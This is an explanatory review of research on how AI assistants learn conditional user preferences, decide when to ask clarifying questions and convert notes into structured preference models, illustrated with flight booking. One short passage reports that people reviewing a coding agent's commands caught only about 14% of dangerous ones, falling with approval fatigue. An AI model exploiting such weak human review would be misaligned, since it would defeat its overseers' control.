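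The models' main difficulty was finding the right conversations. When Kim and colleagues showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet only those that involved the same preference as the new request, its precision rose to 70% and its recall to 85%. They read 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that in 86% the model had taken the preference from the wrong context. Writing a suitable reply was much easier. The models scored between 7.4 and 9.7 out of 10 for satisfying the true preference when they were given it, compared with 4.8 to 7.7 when they had to infer it.

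All of these models are old, but with any model, a travel assistant can avoid much of the problem by saving the purpose of each trip with the booking. When it plans a family trip, it can then look only at earlier family trips. Without that label, the order of the trips could mislead it. The models in *CUPID* did unexpectedly well when a preference had changed, apparently because they relied most on the latest conversations. An assistant that does the same might book Ana's family on a day flight after three work trips in a row.

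### Conditions the assistant has to find out

Sometimes the assistant knows a user's conditional preference but not whether the condition holds. *VitaBench 2.0*, in which Chen and colleagues had agents order deliveries and book travel, includes such tasks. In one, the user drinks high-caffeine coffee in the morning and low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon, and asks the agent to order a coffee for a meeting on the 26th. The agent has to recall the preference, notice that it doesn't know what time the meeting is, and ask.

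Claude models averaged 46.0 out of 100 on ordinary personalised tasks and 27.4 on these. DeepSeek models dropped from 44.1 to 27.8 and GLM models from 36.4 to 19.3. According to Chen and colleagues, agents often went ahead without the missing information.

Learning the preferences was only part of the difficulty. Even when given the true preferences for each task, the Claude models averaged only 51.2 on *VitaBench 2.0*. (This figure appears to cover the whole benchmark, so it isn't directly comparable with the 27.4.) The household-robot study found that learning the preference was the main obstacle, but its models only had to write a plan. In *VitaBench 2.0* the agents had to search, compare and order, with 66 tools across three kinds of service. They often chose popular or highly rated items that didn't match the user's taste.

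Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPTARENA*, measured separately how well agents find the relevant preference and how well they apply it. The agents carried out 480 tasks on a shopping site, a discussion forum and a map site, for fictional users with twelve preferences each. These are the results for the best model, Gemini 3 Pro:

| What the agent had | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 7.7% |
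| Recordings of the user's past browsing | 15.6% |
| All twelve preferences | 68.3% |
| Only what the task required | 82.9% |

The agent's success rate fell by about 15 percentage points when it had to pick out the relevant preference from twelve. It failed on another 17% of the tasks even when it had exactly what it needed. In the runs based on recordings, agents that had the right preference still failed by clicking unsuccessfully, repeating the same steps or not stopping when they had finished. The biggest drop came from having to infer preferences from recordings. The recordings did contain the information, since two people who watched a sample of them identified the preference about 86% of the time.

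Working from recordings, GPT-5.4 completed 20.4% of the tasks that depended on one preference and 5.0% of those that depended on two. That is discouraging for flights, where Ana's preferences about stops, time and seat all apply at once.

### What a structured condition prevents

There is some direct evidence that storing preferences by context helps. In *SimGuide*, Shah (2026) gave three models 47 planning tasks for nine fictional users, each with two to five contexts such as work and family. The models received either the preferences sorted by context, with a rule for which context takes priority, or the five past decisions most similar to the task. Scores for satisfying the user's constraints, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.14 to 0.21 higher with the sorted preferences. Removing only the priority rule lowered the score by up to 0.21. Ana would need such a rule if she took her family along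 to a conference.

The test was small, and two AI judges agreed only weakly on whether the plans met each constraint. Shah also withheld the context of each past decision, so the comparison may show the value of labelling contexts more than that of any particular format. Past bookings labelled "work" and "family" might have done nearly as well.

A table that lists Ana's preferences by the purpose of the trip would prevent several of the failures described above. Once the assistant knows that a trip is for work, a program can look up the right row, and her preferences for family trips don't affect the choice. If the purpose is missing, the program can detect this before anything is booked, whereas an agent that reads the rule in a long history may fail to detect it. The lookup also means that a model doesn't have to decide which preferences apply while it is writing an answer, which is when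 Jang and colleagues found that models tend to apply all of them.

However, someone still has to fill in the trip's purpose. If Ana writes "Denver on Thursday, dinner with Sam", the assistant has to guess whether Sam is a client or a cousin. If the assistant uses a table, a wrong guess changes every preference that depends on the purpose, and the result will still look consistent.

The table also doesn't help when a circumstance has no row. A program that followed the table literally would give Ana's mother the window seat, but a language model that had read about her knee might well choose the aisle. A table can't prevent an agent from making mistakes when it acts, such as clicking the wrong button.

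### When the other options change the choice

A structured condition is of little use when Ana's choice depends on what else is on the list. Suppose she needs a direct day flight for work, and the flights differ only in fare and seat. A standard seat costs $300. A seat with extra legroom costs $380 and is worth $75 more to her than a standard one. A premium seat costs $460 and is worth $150 more to her than a standard one. The standard seat is the best choice, $5 ahead of extra legroom and $10 ahead of premium.

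But suppose that Ana also dislikes giving something up. For each flight she looks at its biggest drawback compared with any other flight on the list, and this bothers her as much as losing a tenth of the amount. The table shows the value of the seat minus the fare, before and after she takes this into account:

| Flight | Seat value minus fare | Score with two flights listed | Score with all three listed |
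|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −300 | −307.50 | −315 |
| Extra legroom | −305 | −313 | −313 |
| Premium | −310 | not listed | −326 |

When the list has only a standard flight and an extra-legroom flight, Ana picks the standard one. Adding a premium flight makes the standard seat $150 worse than the best seat, instead of $75 worse. The extra-legroom flight's biggest drawback is still its $80 higher fare, so Ana now picks that flight, although neither of the original flights has changed.

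No fixed ranking can explain both choices, because her first puts the standard flight above the one with extra legroom and her second reverses that order. Recording the two flights as incomparable allows both choices but doesn't predict when she will make each one. The assistant could treat the list of flights on offer as a condition and keep a separate row for each list, but eight flights can form 247 different lists of two or more.

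Tversky and Simonson (1993), in *Context-Dependent Preferences*, reviewed evidence that people choose in this way, and that adding an option can increase the share of people who pick one of the original ones. In their model, an option's value includes a term for how it compares with the others on offer. Ana's penalty is a simplified version of that term.

Copying this shift would give the assistant a higher match rate than correcting it, since Ana would have picked the extra-legroom flight from the same list. Copying would also be right if her dislike is a real part of the experience. Extra legroom is then $2 better for her, because she would otherwise spend the flight thinking about the better seat. If the dislike is only a passing effect of how the list looked, copying leaves her $5 worse off. The assistant can't tell which is true from her bookings alone, because she makes the same choices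 in both cases.

She might also have learned something from the premium flight, such as that this airline's standard seats are unusually cramped. The assistant can check by asking what she would choose if the premium flight sold out. If she would still take the extra legroom, she now values the seat differently and the assistant should update its record. If she would go back to the standard flight, her choice shifted because the premium flight was on the list.

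Copying would also require the assistant to guess which flights Ana would have seen, because it may search two hundred where she would have looked at five. And it would give sellers an easy way to influence her purchases, since an airline could add a $460 fare mainly to sell more seats at $380. For ordinary bookings, the assistant should therefore compare flights by what their features are worth to Ana, and let the list influence the choice only if she has said she wants it to.

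Even if the assistant corrects for shifts in Ana's choices, its own choices can shift too. As *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) points out, AI agents make decisions in environments that people have designed to shape choices. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes an experiment, ABxLab, that varied prices, ratings, product order and wording for several AI shopping agents and found large, predictable shifts in what they chose. An assistant that uses minimax regret can also change which of two flights it prefers when a third appears, even if its calculations are perfect. An easy safeguard is to rerun the comparison with the flights in a different order and some of the rejected ones removed. If the winner changes, the assistant should find out why before it pays.

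## Whether to ask, and what to ask

An assistant has to judge which questions are worth the user's time. When Ana writes "Denver on Thursday, dinner with Sam", her assistant can ask whether Sam is a client or a cousin. It can also ask which airline she likes, whether she wants a meal and how much legroom she needs, but answering all these questions could take her as long as booking the flight herself.

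### The price of a wrong booking

A Bayesian assistant estimates how much it expects the answer to a question to improve its choice, then subtracts the downsides of asking, including the time it takes Ana to answer, the interruption and any rise in the fare while the assistant waits for her. The result is the *value of information*, and the assistant should ask only if this is positive.

Suppose the assistant has narrowed a work trip down to a one-stop day flight and a direct overnight flight, and is 60% sure the traveler wants the day flight. A wrong booking costs her $40, so booking the day flight now loses her 0.4 × $40 = $16 on average. If the assistant asks first and she answers correctly, she loses only the $5 cost of the question, so asking leaves her $11 better off on average.

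With two flights, a probability p that the assistant's guess is right, a loss L from a wrong booking and a cost c of asking, the assistant should ask when

(1 − p) · L > c.

At these prices, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 87.5% sure. Ana's answer can also be wrong, for example if she misreads the times. If that happens one time in ten, an average loss of $4 remains after she answers, and asking leaves her $7 better off on average instead of $11.

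Now suppose that Ana can change a wrong booking for $6. Booking without asking loses her 0.4 × $6 = $2.40 on average, which is less than the $5 cost of a question, so the assistant should just book. Even if it had no idea which flight she wanted, a guess would lose her only $3 on average. If Ana corrects a wrong booking, the assistant also learns as much for later trips as it would have from her answer.

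This assumes that she notices the mistake while she can still change the ticket. If she notices in time only half the time, a wrong booking costs her $23 on average, halfway between $6 and $40. Booking without asking then loses $9.20 on average, so the assistant should ask. With these figures, it should book without asking only if she would catch at least 81% of its mistakes in time.

### Informative questions that change nothing

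A common approach is to ask whatever most reduces the assistant's uncertainty, and to stop when little is left, but the answers may not help the assistant choose. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the traveller has to arrive can help the assistant choose between them, but asking about her favourite airline can't, even though the answer may reveal a good deal about her.

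Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and an even chance between two possibilities amounts to one bit. Here are three things that Ana's assistant might not know:

| Unknown | Odds | Uncertainty removed by asking | Average loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which airline she prefers, when both flights are on the same one | 50/50 | 1 bit | $0 |
| Which of the two flights she wants, when a wrong booking costs $40 | 60/40 | 0.97 bits | $16 |
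| Whether her meeting is still on Tuesday, when a ticket for the wrong day costs $400 | 90/10 | 0.47 bits | $40 |

An assistant that tries to remove as much uncertainty as possible would ask these questions in exactly the wrong order. An algorithm for learning Ana's CP-net can make a similar mistake. It would ask about seats even if both flights had only window seats left, because it aims to complete the network, not to make this booking. (Minimax regret does take the available flights into account, but it looks at the worst case instead of the average.)

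Leaving aside the burden of asking, information never has a negative value for an assistant that makes the best use of it. Real agents sometimes ignore or misread an answer, so a question can do harm even when asking it is no burden. Huang and colleagues therefore measure what a question is worth to a particular agent. They start the agent several times from the same point in a conversation, make it ask the question in some runs, let it choose its own next step in the others, and compare the average results. If the agent would have asked the same question anyway, making it ask adds nothing.

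They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on these comparisons, together with a second component that predicts which questions will help. On a simulated travel task, the combined system scored 13.2 percentage points above the best competing method. The value of a question changed during training as the agent got better at using answers. In all six settings where they tested this, updating the predictions worked better than keeping the original ones.

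### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the same principle without training the model. Their system, REVOIR, needs no list of attributes, because it holds its guesses about what the user wants as ordinary sentences with weights. It works like this:

1. A language model writes several hypotheses, such as "Ana would rather change planes than fly overnight". It scores each one from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far, and the system rescales the scores so that they add up to 1.
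2. The model drafts several questions and imagines how the user would answer each one if each hypothesis were true.
3. For every imagined answer, the system revises the weights, drafts an action and scores it against the hypotheses. The average score, less the cost of the question and the answer, is the value of asking.
4. The system scores the action it would take now in the same way. It asks only if asking has the higher value.

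If the user can correct mistakes, the value of acting also includes the expected benefit of a correction. REVOIR sets the chance of a correction at 1 minus the weight of its leading hypothesis. For Ana's two flights, that chance would be 40%. In one of the tests, users could also set how many words they were willing to read and write per message. Messages within the limit carry no penalty, and the penalty rises steadily for longer ones.

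The assistant uses the imagined answers only to decide whether a question is worth asking. The user still gives the real answer, unlike in systems where a language model answers for them.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a benchmark in which an agent prepares meals in a simulated household for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions on this benchmark satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than an agent that always asked. Around half of its lead over the trained model came from reading other users' preferences as examples. Without those examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as the agent that always asked, but with an eleventh of the questions.

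A second test used ambiguous questions, with a simulated user who had one meaning in mind. The researchers compared REVOIR with a version that aims to reduce uncertainty. The two would be the same if the assistant's only goal were to assign a high probability to what the user meant. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the uncertainty version needed 5.3 clarifying questions to reach its best correctness score, 0.540 out of 1. REVOIR scored 0.537 with 1.9 questions and 0.553 with 5.6, so its advantage was mostly in needing fewer questions. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR needed the fewest questions and corrections in total.

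Extra reasoning didn't give ordinary models the same judgment. GPT-5.4-mini asked fewer questions when the researchers let it reason for longer, and above the "low" setting it asked hardly any. Its answers improved only a little, and not consistently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other reasoning models and infer that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the request. These were small models, but the finding suggests that more reasoning about Ana's flight won't necessarily help a model notice when it should ask her.

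REVOIR's main weakness is that it can make bad decisions when its weights are wrong. Suppose the assistant gives the day flight a weight of 90%, but guesses like this one are right only 60% of the time. It expects to lose $4, so it doesn't ask, but it loses $16 on average. Another limitation is that language models played all the users in these tests. People who checked the simulated user's decisions to accept or reject answers in the second test agreed with 72 of 89.

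### Interviews before delegation

REVOIR selects its questions after it receives a request. An assistant can also interview its principal beforehand, as Claude did with the employees in Project Deal. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea as "generative active task elicitation" (GATE).

In the study, a language model predicted the judgments of 388 people on three subjects: which news articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses are valid. Some participants spent five minutes answering questions from GPT-4, which were open-ended, yes-or-no, or about an invented case for the person to judge. Others spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences. For news articles, additional groups labelled real articles from a fixed collection.

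The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer in a new case. If it put 80% on "yes", it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers tracked this score minute by minute, so a method earned more credit for learning something useful early.

The open-ended questions did better than the written paragraphs for news articles and email addresses, and about as well for moral judgments. They also did better than the fixed articles. Participants generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and the yes-or-no questions and invented cases less demanding. They also reported that the interviews raised points they hadn't thought of.

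The paragraphs about email addresses made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. This may be chance, but some people did describe rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". Asking about an invented case can expose an exception like this before the assistant acts on the rule.

An interview might also change what people want. Li and colleagues compared the final judgments of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and found no such effect. This is reassuring, but the result may not carry over to a booking assistant, which may have an incentive to finish quickly. GPT-4 had no incentive to favor either answer.

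In a revised version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that they had too few participants to establish some of the differences, with only 20 to 30 people for each combination of method and topic. None of the topics involved paying for anything, so the study doesn't show whether an interview would get Ana to say how much a day flight is worth to her.

### Learning to ask better questions

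GPT-4 conducted these interviews without any special training. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a smaller model on its own best questions. The model held ten short conversations for each pairing of a task with a simulated user. GPT-4, which was given all the information about the user, wrote an ideal reply. The researchers kept the conversation that made this reply most probable and trained the model on it. After two rounds of training, the model's replies were better than the original model's on 72% of tasks. A version trained only on the questions got worse at replying, so training an assistant only to ask can damage its ability to act.

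The person must also be able to answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this by removing details from software bug reports, which cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Users could more easily answer questions about what they had observed, such as an error message, than about the program's internal state. Asking more questions often didn't help, because the extra ones added irrelevant material.

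The researchers then trained a small model to ask for details that matter to the repair and that users are likely to know. With its questions, an agent fixed as many bugs as with GPT-5's, although the small model asked 3.0 questions per bug and GPT-5 asked 5.1. GPT-5 also played the user, so these figures may not hold for real people. But the principle is sensible for flights too. Ana can easily say whether she needs to be rested on Tuesday morning, and would struggle to say what an hour of sleep is worth to her. (If she has never faced the choice, an example or an explanation may help more than any question.)

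Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, let real people decide how much effort to spend. Their 76 participants each saw a picture and wrote a prompt to recreate it. An assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and participants could stop whenever they liked. In half of the rounds the assistant was an ordinary Qwen3-8B model. In the other half it was the same model after training with simulated users, in which it earned a reward for each hidden detail that its final description recovered. These were the averages per round:

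| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity between the description and the original | 0.018 | 0.035 |

People got better results in less time with the trained assistant, but they read and wrote more because its questions and their answers were longer. The number of questions alone is therefore a poor measure of effort. The flat $5 in Ana's example has the same flaw, since comparing two itineraries takes her more effort than saying whether Sam is a client.

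People stopped sooner with the better assistant, which the simulations hadn't predicted. Pranav and colleagues suggest that people stop when they feel they have said enough. Training the assistant with impatient simulated users didn't help. When tested with impatient users and a set number of questions, it recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient ones. Both versions recovered less when they could decide when to stop, because they stopped too early.

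The participants also had an easier task than Ana, because they could look at the picture whenever they wanted. Ana has nothing comparable to consult about what she wants from a flight.

### Early and late questions

The value of an answer also depends on what the agent has already done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it at a chosen point while the agent was working. They ran 84 versions of tasks more than 6,000 times in all. The table shows results for tasks that required 6 to 20 actions with software tools. Each figure is the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

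| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the task | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that is missing the goal doesn't know exactly what to deliver, and one that is missing an input doesn't know which data to use. Information about the goal helped a lot when it came 10% of the way through the task, but much less by 30%, because the agent had by then built on a wrong assumption. Information about inputs lost its value more slowly, but it helped less to begin with, and at 50% the benefit was only three points.

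Some kinds of information may still help an agent late in a task. In one set of programming tasks run by Gulati and colleagues, agents that learned about a missing constraint after 90% of the work succeeded more often than agents that never learned of it (0.68 versus 0.56). Yet Gulati and colleagues write in their summary that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The groups were small, so exactly how success varies with the timing of clarification is uncertain.

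In a separate test of 300 sessions, the researchers let three models ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A first question halfway through comes too late if the agent has misunderstood the goal. Newer models may well do better.

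Ana's assistant should ask early whether a trip is for work, since that affects the whole search. It should wait to ask whether she would rather have a stop or a night flight until it has seen which flights are available. There may be a direct day flight, which would make the question unnecessary. If there isn't, Ana can answer more easily with two real itineraries and fares in front of her. The assistant should ask before it buys a nonrefundable ticket, because after that her answer can no longer affect that trip.

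### Several tasks and one person

So far Ana has had to answer only one assistant. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a person with several agents at work, each missing one piece of information. An agent can search for it in records such as old emails, work on other parts of its task, or submit a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

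The right order for the questions can depend on the whole queue. In an example adapted from Wang and colleagues, one agent is booking Ana's flight, another is booking her hotel and a third is buying a present for her daughter. An hour's delay costs her $4 for the flight, $1 for the hotel and 50 cents for the present. The flight agent has a 75% chance of finding what it needs in her emails, the hotel agent has a 10% chance and the present agent has no chance. A search takes an hour, Ana can answer one question an hour, and each search or question costs a few cents.

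If only the flight and hotel questions are in the queue, she should answer the flight question first, for an expected total cost of $6.10 rather than $6.14. If the question about the present is also waiting, she should start with the hotel, for an expected total of $7.36 rather than $7.65. The flight agent will probably find its answer in the emails while she does this, so she can turn to the present next. If she started with the flight, the hotel and present questions would probably both still need her answer. The best order of the flight and hotel questions depends on what else is in the queue, so a priority score that each agent works out from its own question alone can't give the right order in both cases.

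Wang and colleagues' solution adds up the extra cost of sharing one person between each pair of tasks. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it cost on average 0.07% more than the best possible plan, and 18% to 31% less than three simple rules, one of which was to ask the most urgent question without searching first. It saved only 1.1% compared with a method that plans each task well but ignores the queue, though that saving grew to 12% in simulations with 48 tasks. Ana would hardly notice the difference with three errands, but someone running dozens of agents might.

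The model also shows why an assistant can sometimes do better by asking more. An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while it works. It should then keep searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. In one of the paper's examples, being able to withdraw questions lowers the total cost slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, but raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%.

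Wang and colleagues assume that agents never act on a guess and that every answer is correct. REVOIR is designed to decide when a guess is good enough, but it deals with one task at a time. An assistant that handles all of Ana's errands would need to make that decision across many tasks.

### Approving without reading

Many systems ask for approval of what they are about to do instead of asking what the person wants. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that approval can become a habit, although it adds that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate doesn't show how many requests people read. An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto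 mode*, describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The developer site Hyrax reports a more direct test by Anthropic, in which people reviewed commands that included dangerous ones. They stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Early in a session they stopped about 17%, and after 50 or more requests about 5%. An automatic filter stopped 89% of the same commands. These are second-hand figures, and Anthropic was using them to explain why it had made the filter the default. According to Hyrax, users also rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands. (The plans may also have contained more to object to.)

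Ana would probably spot a wrong flight more easily than a programmer spots a dangerous command, because she knows when she wants to travel. But cheap changes would make it safe to skip the question only if she caught at least 81% of wrong bookings, and she is less likely to do that after a long run of routine requests. Each unnecessary request takes a few seconds to approve and also makes her less likely to read the next one.

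A question that asks Ana to choose between the day flight and the overnight flight is harder to answer by reflex than an "Approve" button. The assistant should also be careful about what it learns from approvals. If she approves an overnight flight without reading the request and never complains, the assistant may record that she likes to fly at night, though her approval shows only that she pressed the button.

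## Turning text into a structured model

An ordinary program can rank flights using a table of preferences but not using Ana's note. Few people would want to fill in a table by hand, but a language model can read the note and fill it in for them.

### From Ana's note to five rows

The procedure has five steps:

1. Ana writes a note or talks to the assistant. The text can also come from an interview like those in the GATE study, or from a model that summarises her past choices.
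2. A language model picks out the attributes, the preferred values and the conditions on each preference. If the assistant needs a utility function, the model also has to supply weights.
3. A program checks that no row is missing and that the rows don't contradict each other.
4. The assistant reads the result back to Ana, who corrects it.
5. An optimizer ranks the available flights with the corrected model. If many people want the same things, a market mechanism such as an auction uses everyone's models to decide who gets what.

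For Ana's note, the second step should produce this:

| Ana's words | Attribute | When | Preferred order |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I prefer direct flights" | Stops | always | direct ≻ one-stop |
| "For work I want to fly by day" | Time | work | day ≻ overnight |
| "With my family I want to fly overnight" | Time | family | overnight ≻ day |
| "I like an aisle seat by day" | Seat | day flight | aisle ≻ window |
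| "and a window seat overnight" | Seat | overnight flight | window ≻ aisle |

All five rows of Ana's CP-net are correct, but she also wrote "because I can't sleep in a seat", and the table has no place for a reason. Without the reason, a program can't determine whether an evening flight that lands at 10 p.m. counts as a day flight. The program needs a cut-off hour, which the language model has to make up.

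A model can also overgeneralize from the reason. If it turns "I can't sleep in a seat" into a general rule against night flights, the rule contradicts the row for family trips. Ana evidently has another, unstated reason for flying overnight with her family.

The five rows also leave six pairs of flights unranked. A utility function would rank them, but her note contains no numbers.

### Getting numbers from a paragraph

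In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) had a language model supply such numbers for real people. They recruited 781 workers on Prolific, a website where people do short paid tasks such as surveys. Each worker wrote a paragraph of guidance for a friend who would pick tasks on their behalf, then ranked 50 realistic tasks that differed in content, length and pay. Workers could earn a bonus if their paragraph accurately described the tastes in their ranking.

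The researchers then had the model answer questions about gambles, much as a decision analyst would ask the worker. The worker's top-ranked task got a utility of 1. The task that seemed to the model to fit the paragraph worst got 0. For each of the others, the model estimated the probability p at which the worker would be equally happy with two offers: that task for certain, or a gamble that gave the favourite with probability p and the worst task otherwise. The task's utility is then

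u = p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p.

The workers' own rankings were a poor standard for judging these utilities, because most had sorted only part of the list. Putting 50 shuffled items in order takes about 39 moves on average, but about 19 would have been enough to produce the workers' final lists. They mostly moved their favourites to the top and left the middle alone. Teams of MBA students did much the same with a list of 31 companies, even though their ranking determined which company they would work with for a semester. The model's order agreed with the workers' rankings far better than a random order would, and it agreed more closely for workers who had made more moves.

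For a better test, the researchers placed each worker in two simulated markets of 50 people, in which everyone could get at most one task. In one market the others had similar tastes, so many people competed for the same tasks, and in the other they had different tastes. Three mechanisms assigned the tasks:

- In *random serial dictatorship*, people take turns in a random order, and each gets the task they ranked highest among those left.
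- In the *job application game*, each person applies for one task. If several people apply for the same one, a random applicant gets it and the rest get nothing.
- In the *Hylland-Zeckhauser* mechanism, everyone gets the same amount of artificial money and spends it on chances of getting particular tasks. This requires knowing how much better one task is than another, so it used the model's utilities.

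Two days later, 704 of the workers returned and chose among the tasks that the three mechanisms had assigned them in one of the markets, without knowing which mechanism had assigned which task. With little competition, about 45% chose the task from the application game, about 35% chose the one from serial dictatorship, and fewer chose the one based on the model's utilities. With heavy competition, the share choosing the task based on the model's utilities rose substantially, and the share choosing the application game's task fell to about 30%.

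Rusak and colleagues write in their abstract that participants preferred the model's matches to simpler alternatives under heavy competition. But the most popular task in that condition came from serial dictatorship, which used the workers' own rankings. So the experiment shows that a short paragraph can produce useful numbers, but not that the numbers are better than a ranking. The mechanisms also differed in more than the source of the preferences, so running serial dictatorship twice, once with the workers' rankings and once with the model's, would have been a cleaner comparison.

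Ana's note contains less information about trade-offs than the model needs. By the dollar values in her utility table, her best flight for work is worth $130, a one-stop day flight with an aisle seat is worth $80, and a direct overnight flight with a window seat is worth $60. Dividing by $130 gives the last two flights utilities of about 0.62 and 0.46. A model that has only her note could just as well estimate 0.45 and 0.55, which would reverse their order, because both pairs of numbers are consistent with all five rows.

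### Letting a model answer for the person

A language model can answer a learning program's questions on the person's behalf instead of estimating the numbers directly. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried this with simulated students choosing university courses. Some business schools already ask students to enter a value for each course on a form and to add adjustments for pairs of courses that go well or badly together. Students often make mistakes on this form. A newer method also asks them to compare pairs of schedules, which is easier but takes many questions.

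In the new system, each student filled in the form and wrote a single statement. A language model used the statement to answer the comparison questions, and a learning program combined the model's answers with the form. The value of the students' schedules rose by 19.3% compared with using the form alone, and students preferred the new schedule 74% of the time. When the simulated students answered 20 comparisons themselves, the gain was 14.2%.

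The model answered at least 71% of the comparisons correctly. When asked for an answer straight away, it sometimes invented details, especially if the statement was long. It did better when it first had to list the courses in each schedule and then go through the student's preferences and which courses complemented each other or overlapped. The learning program also allowed for wrong answers. Soumalias and colleagues prove that a student's true values still minimise the program's training error if the model is right more than half the time. This works well for errors scattered over many questions. But if a model misreads one sentence of Ana's note, it may get every question about that sentence wrong in the same way, and asking more such questions would only reinforce the mistake.

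Another language model wrote the students' statements from their exact utilities, while the forms contained realistic mistakes. This probably favoured the statements, because a real student who misjudges a trade-off on a form may also misjudge it in a paragraph. Soumalias and colleagues report that the gains remained when the statements were less detailed or less accurate. The simulation also did not limit course places, so it tested how well the system learned preferences but not how well it allocated popular courses.

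Huang and colleagues, whose auctions needed only a fifth of the usual number of questions, combined a person's answers with a model's guesses. Their bidders were also simulated, by language models with short descriptions to act out, such as a shopper with $7 who likes only red fruit. The structured model in these auctions is a list of bundles of goods with a value for each. The value of any other bundle b is that of the most valuable listed bundle it contains:

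v(b) = max v(b′), over all listed bundles b′ contained in b.

The classical method adds a bundle to the list by asking the bidder for its value, then asking again with one item removed at a time to find out which items matter. In some of the new designs, a language model reads the whole conversation and estimates values for the bundles that nobody has asked about. It never overwrites a value that the bidder gave, and it multiplies each estimate by 0.75 to avoid bidding too much. Ana's assistant could discount its guesses in the same way. If it guesses that a day flight is worth $80 more to her, it could spend at most $60 extra until she confirms the figure.

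### Errors in translation

Invented weights look the same as weights that Ana supplied, and in the study of rental flats they did worse than a prior that was the same for everyone. The assistant should therefore mark them as guesses.

Exceptions disappear when the table has no attribute for them. Suppose Ana adds "unless I'd have to get up before five" to her preference for day flights on work trips. If the developer has limited the model to stops, time and seat, it produces the same five rows as before. An automated check would find no errors, because no row is missing and none contradicts another. The assistant might then book her on a 6 a.m. flight.

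A model can also turn a preference into a strict requirement. In Zhang and colleagues' travel tasks, the simulated users' requests became lists of conditions that every plan had to meet. A planner that applied these conditions strictly produced an acceptable plan in only 12% of tasks, barely more than the 8% it produced without them.

Zhang and colleagues let a condition include a trade-off. For Ana's work trips, the condition could be "by day, or overnight if it saves at least $70". With a strict rule to fly by day, the assistant would pay any fare for a day flight and would find nothing to book if there weren't one.

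The reverse mistake is to treat a strict requirement as a preference. One worker in the study by Rusak and colleagues had no webcam or microphone and asked to avoid tasks that needed them. The worker also wanted tasks that paid at least a dollar, but called this "more of a preference and not a requirement". Both points go into a single score between 0 and 1 for each task, so a well-paid task that needs a webcam could score fairly well even though the worker couldn't do it.

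A numeric score also omits the reason for a preference. Another worker avoided tasks about animals because one had included upsetting images without a warning. A low score for every animal task would also apply to a survey about pet food, which this worker might not have minded.

### Whether people would catch the errors

Reading the model back to Ana lets her correct it, and she would probably notice a wrong row, such as "With your family, you prefer to fly by day". An omission is much harder to notice. All five sentences in the summary would be true, and she would have to compare them with her note to see that the exception about getting up early was missing. She also could not easily tell whether "$70 more for a day flight" was right if she had never thought about it in dollars.

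Rusak and colleagues didn't have the workers check the model's utilities, and simulated students and bidders can't show how carefully real people would check their own. In related work, people reviewing a programming agent's commands missed most of the dangerous ones, and participants in the lottery experiment couldn't tell which record would represent them better. Ana's table is shorter and about something she knows well, so she should do better, but an assistant shouldn't rely on her approval alone.

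Showing her flights may work better than showing her rows. Zhang and colleagues compared agents that asked simulated users about their preferences with agents that showed them concrete plans, using the same model and the same limit on feedback. They scored each revised request from 0 to 100, and a request scored high if it let through most of the acceptable plans and few of the others. Showing plans raised the score by 9.7 points with Gemini 3.6 Flash and by 11.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These gains are large, since the best of the 14 agents that chose their own approach scored only 14.0.

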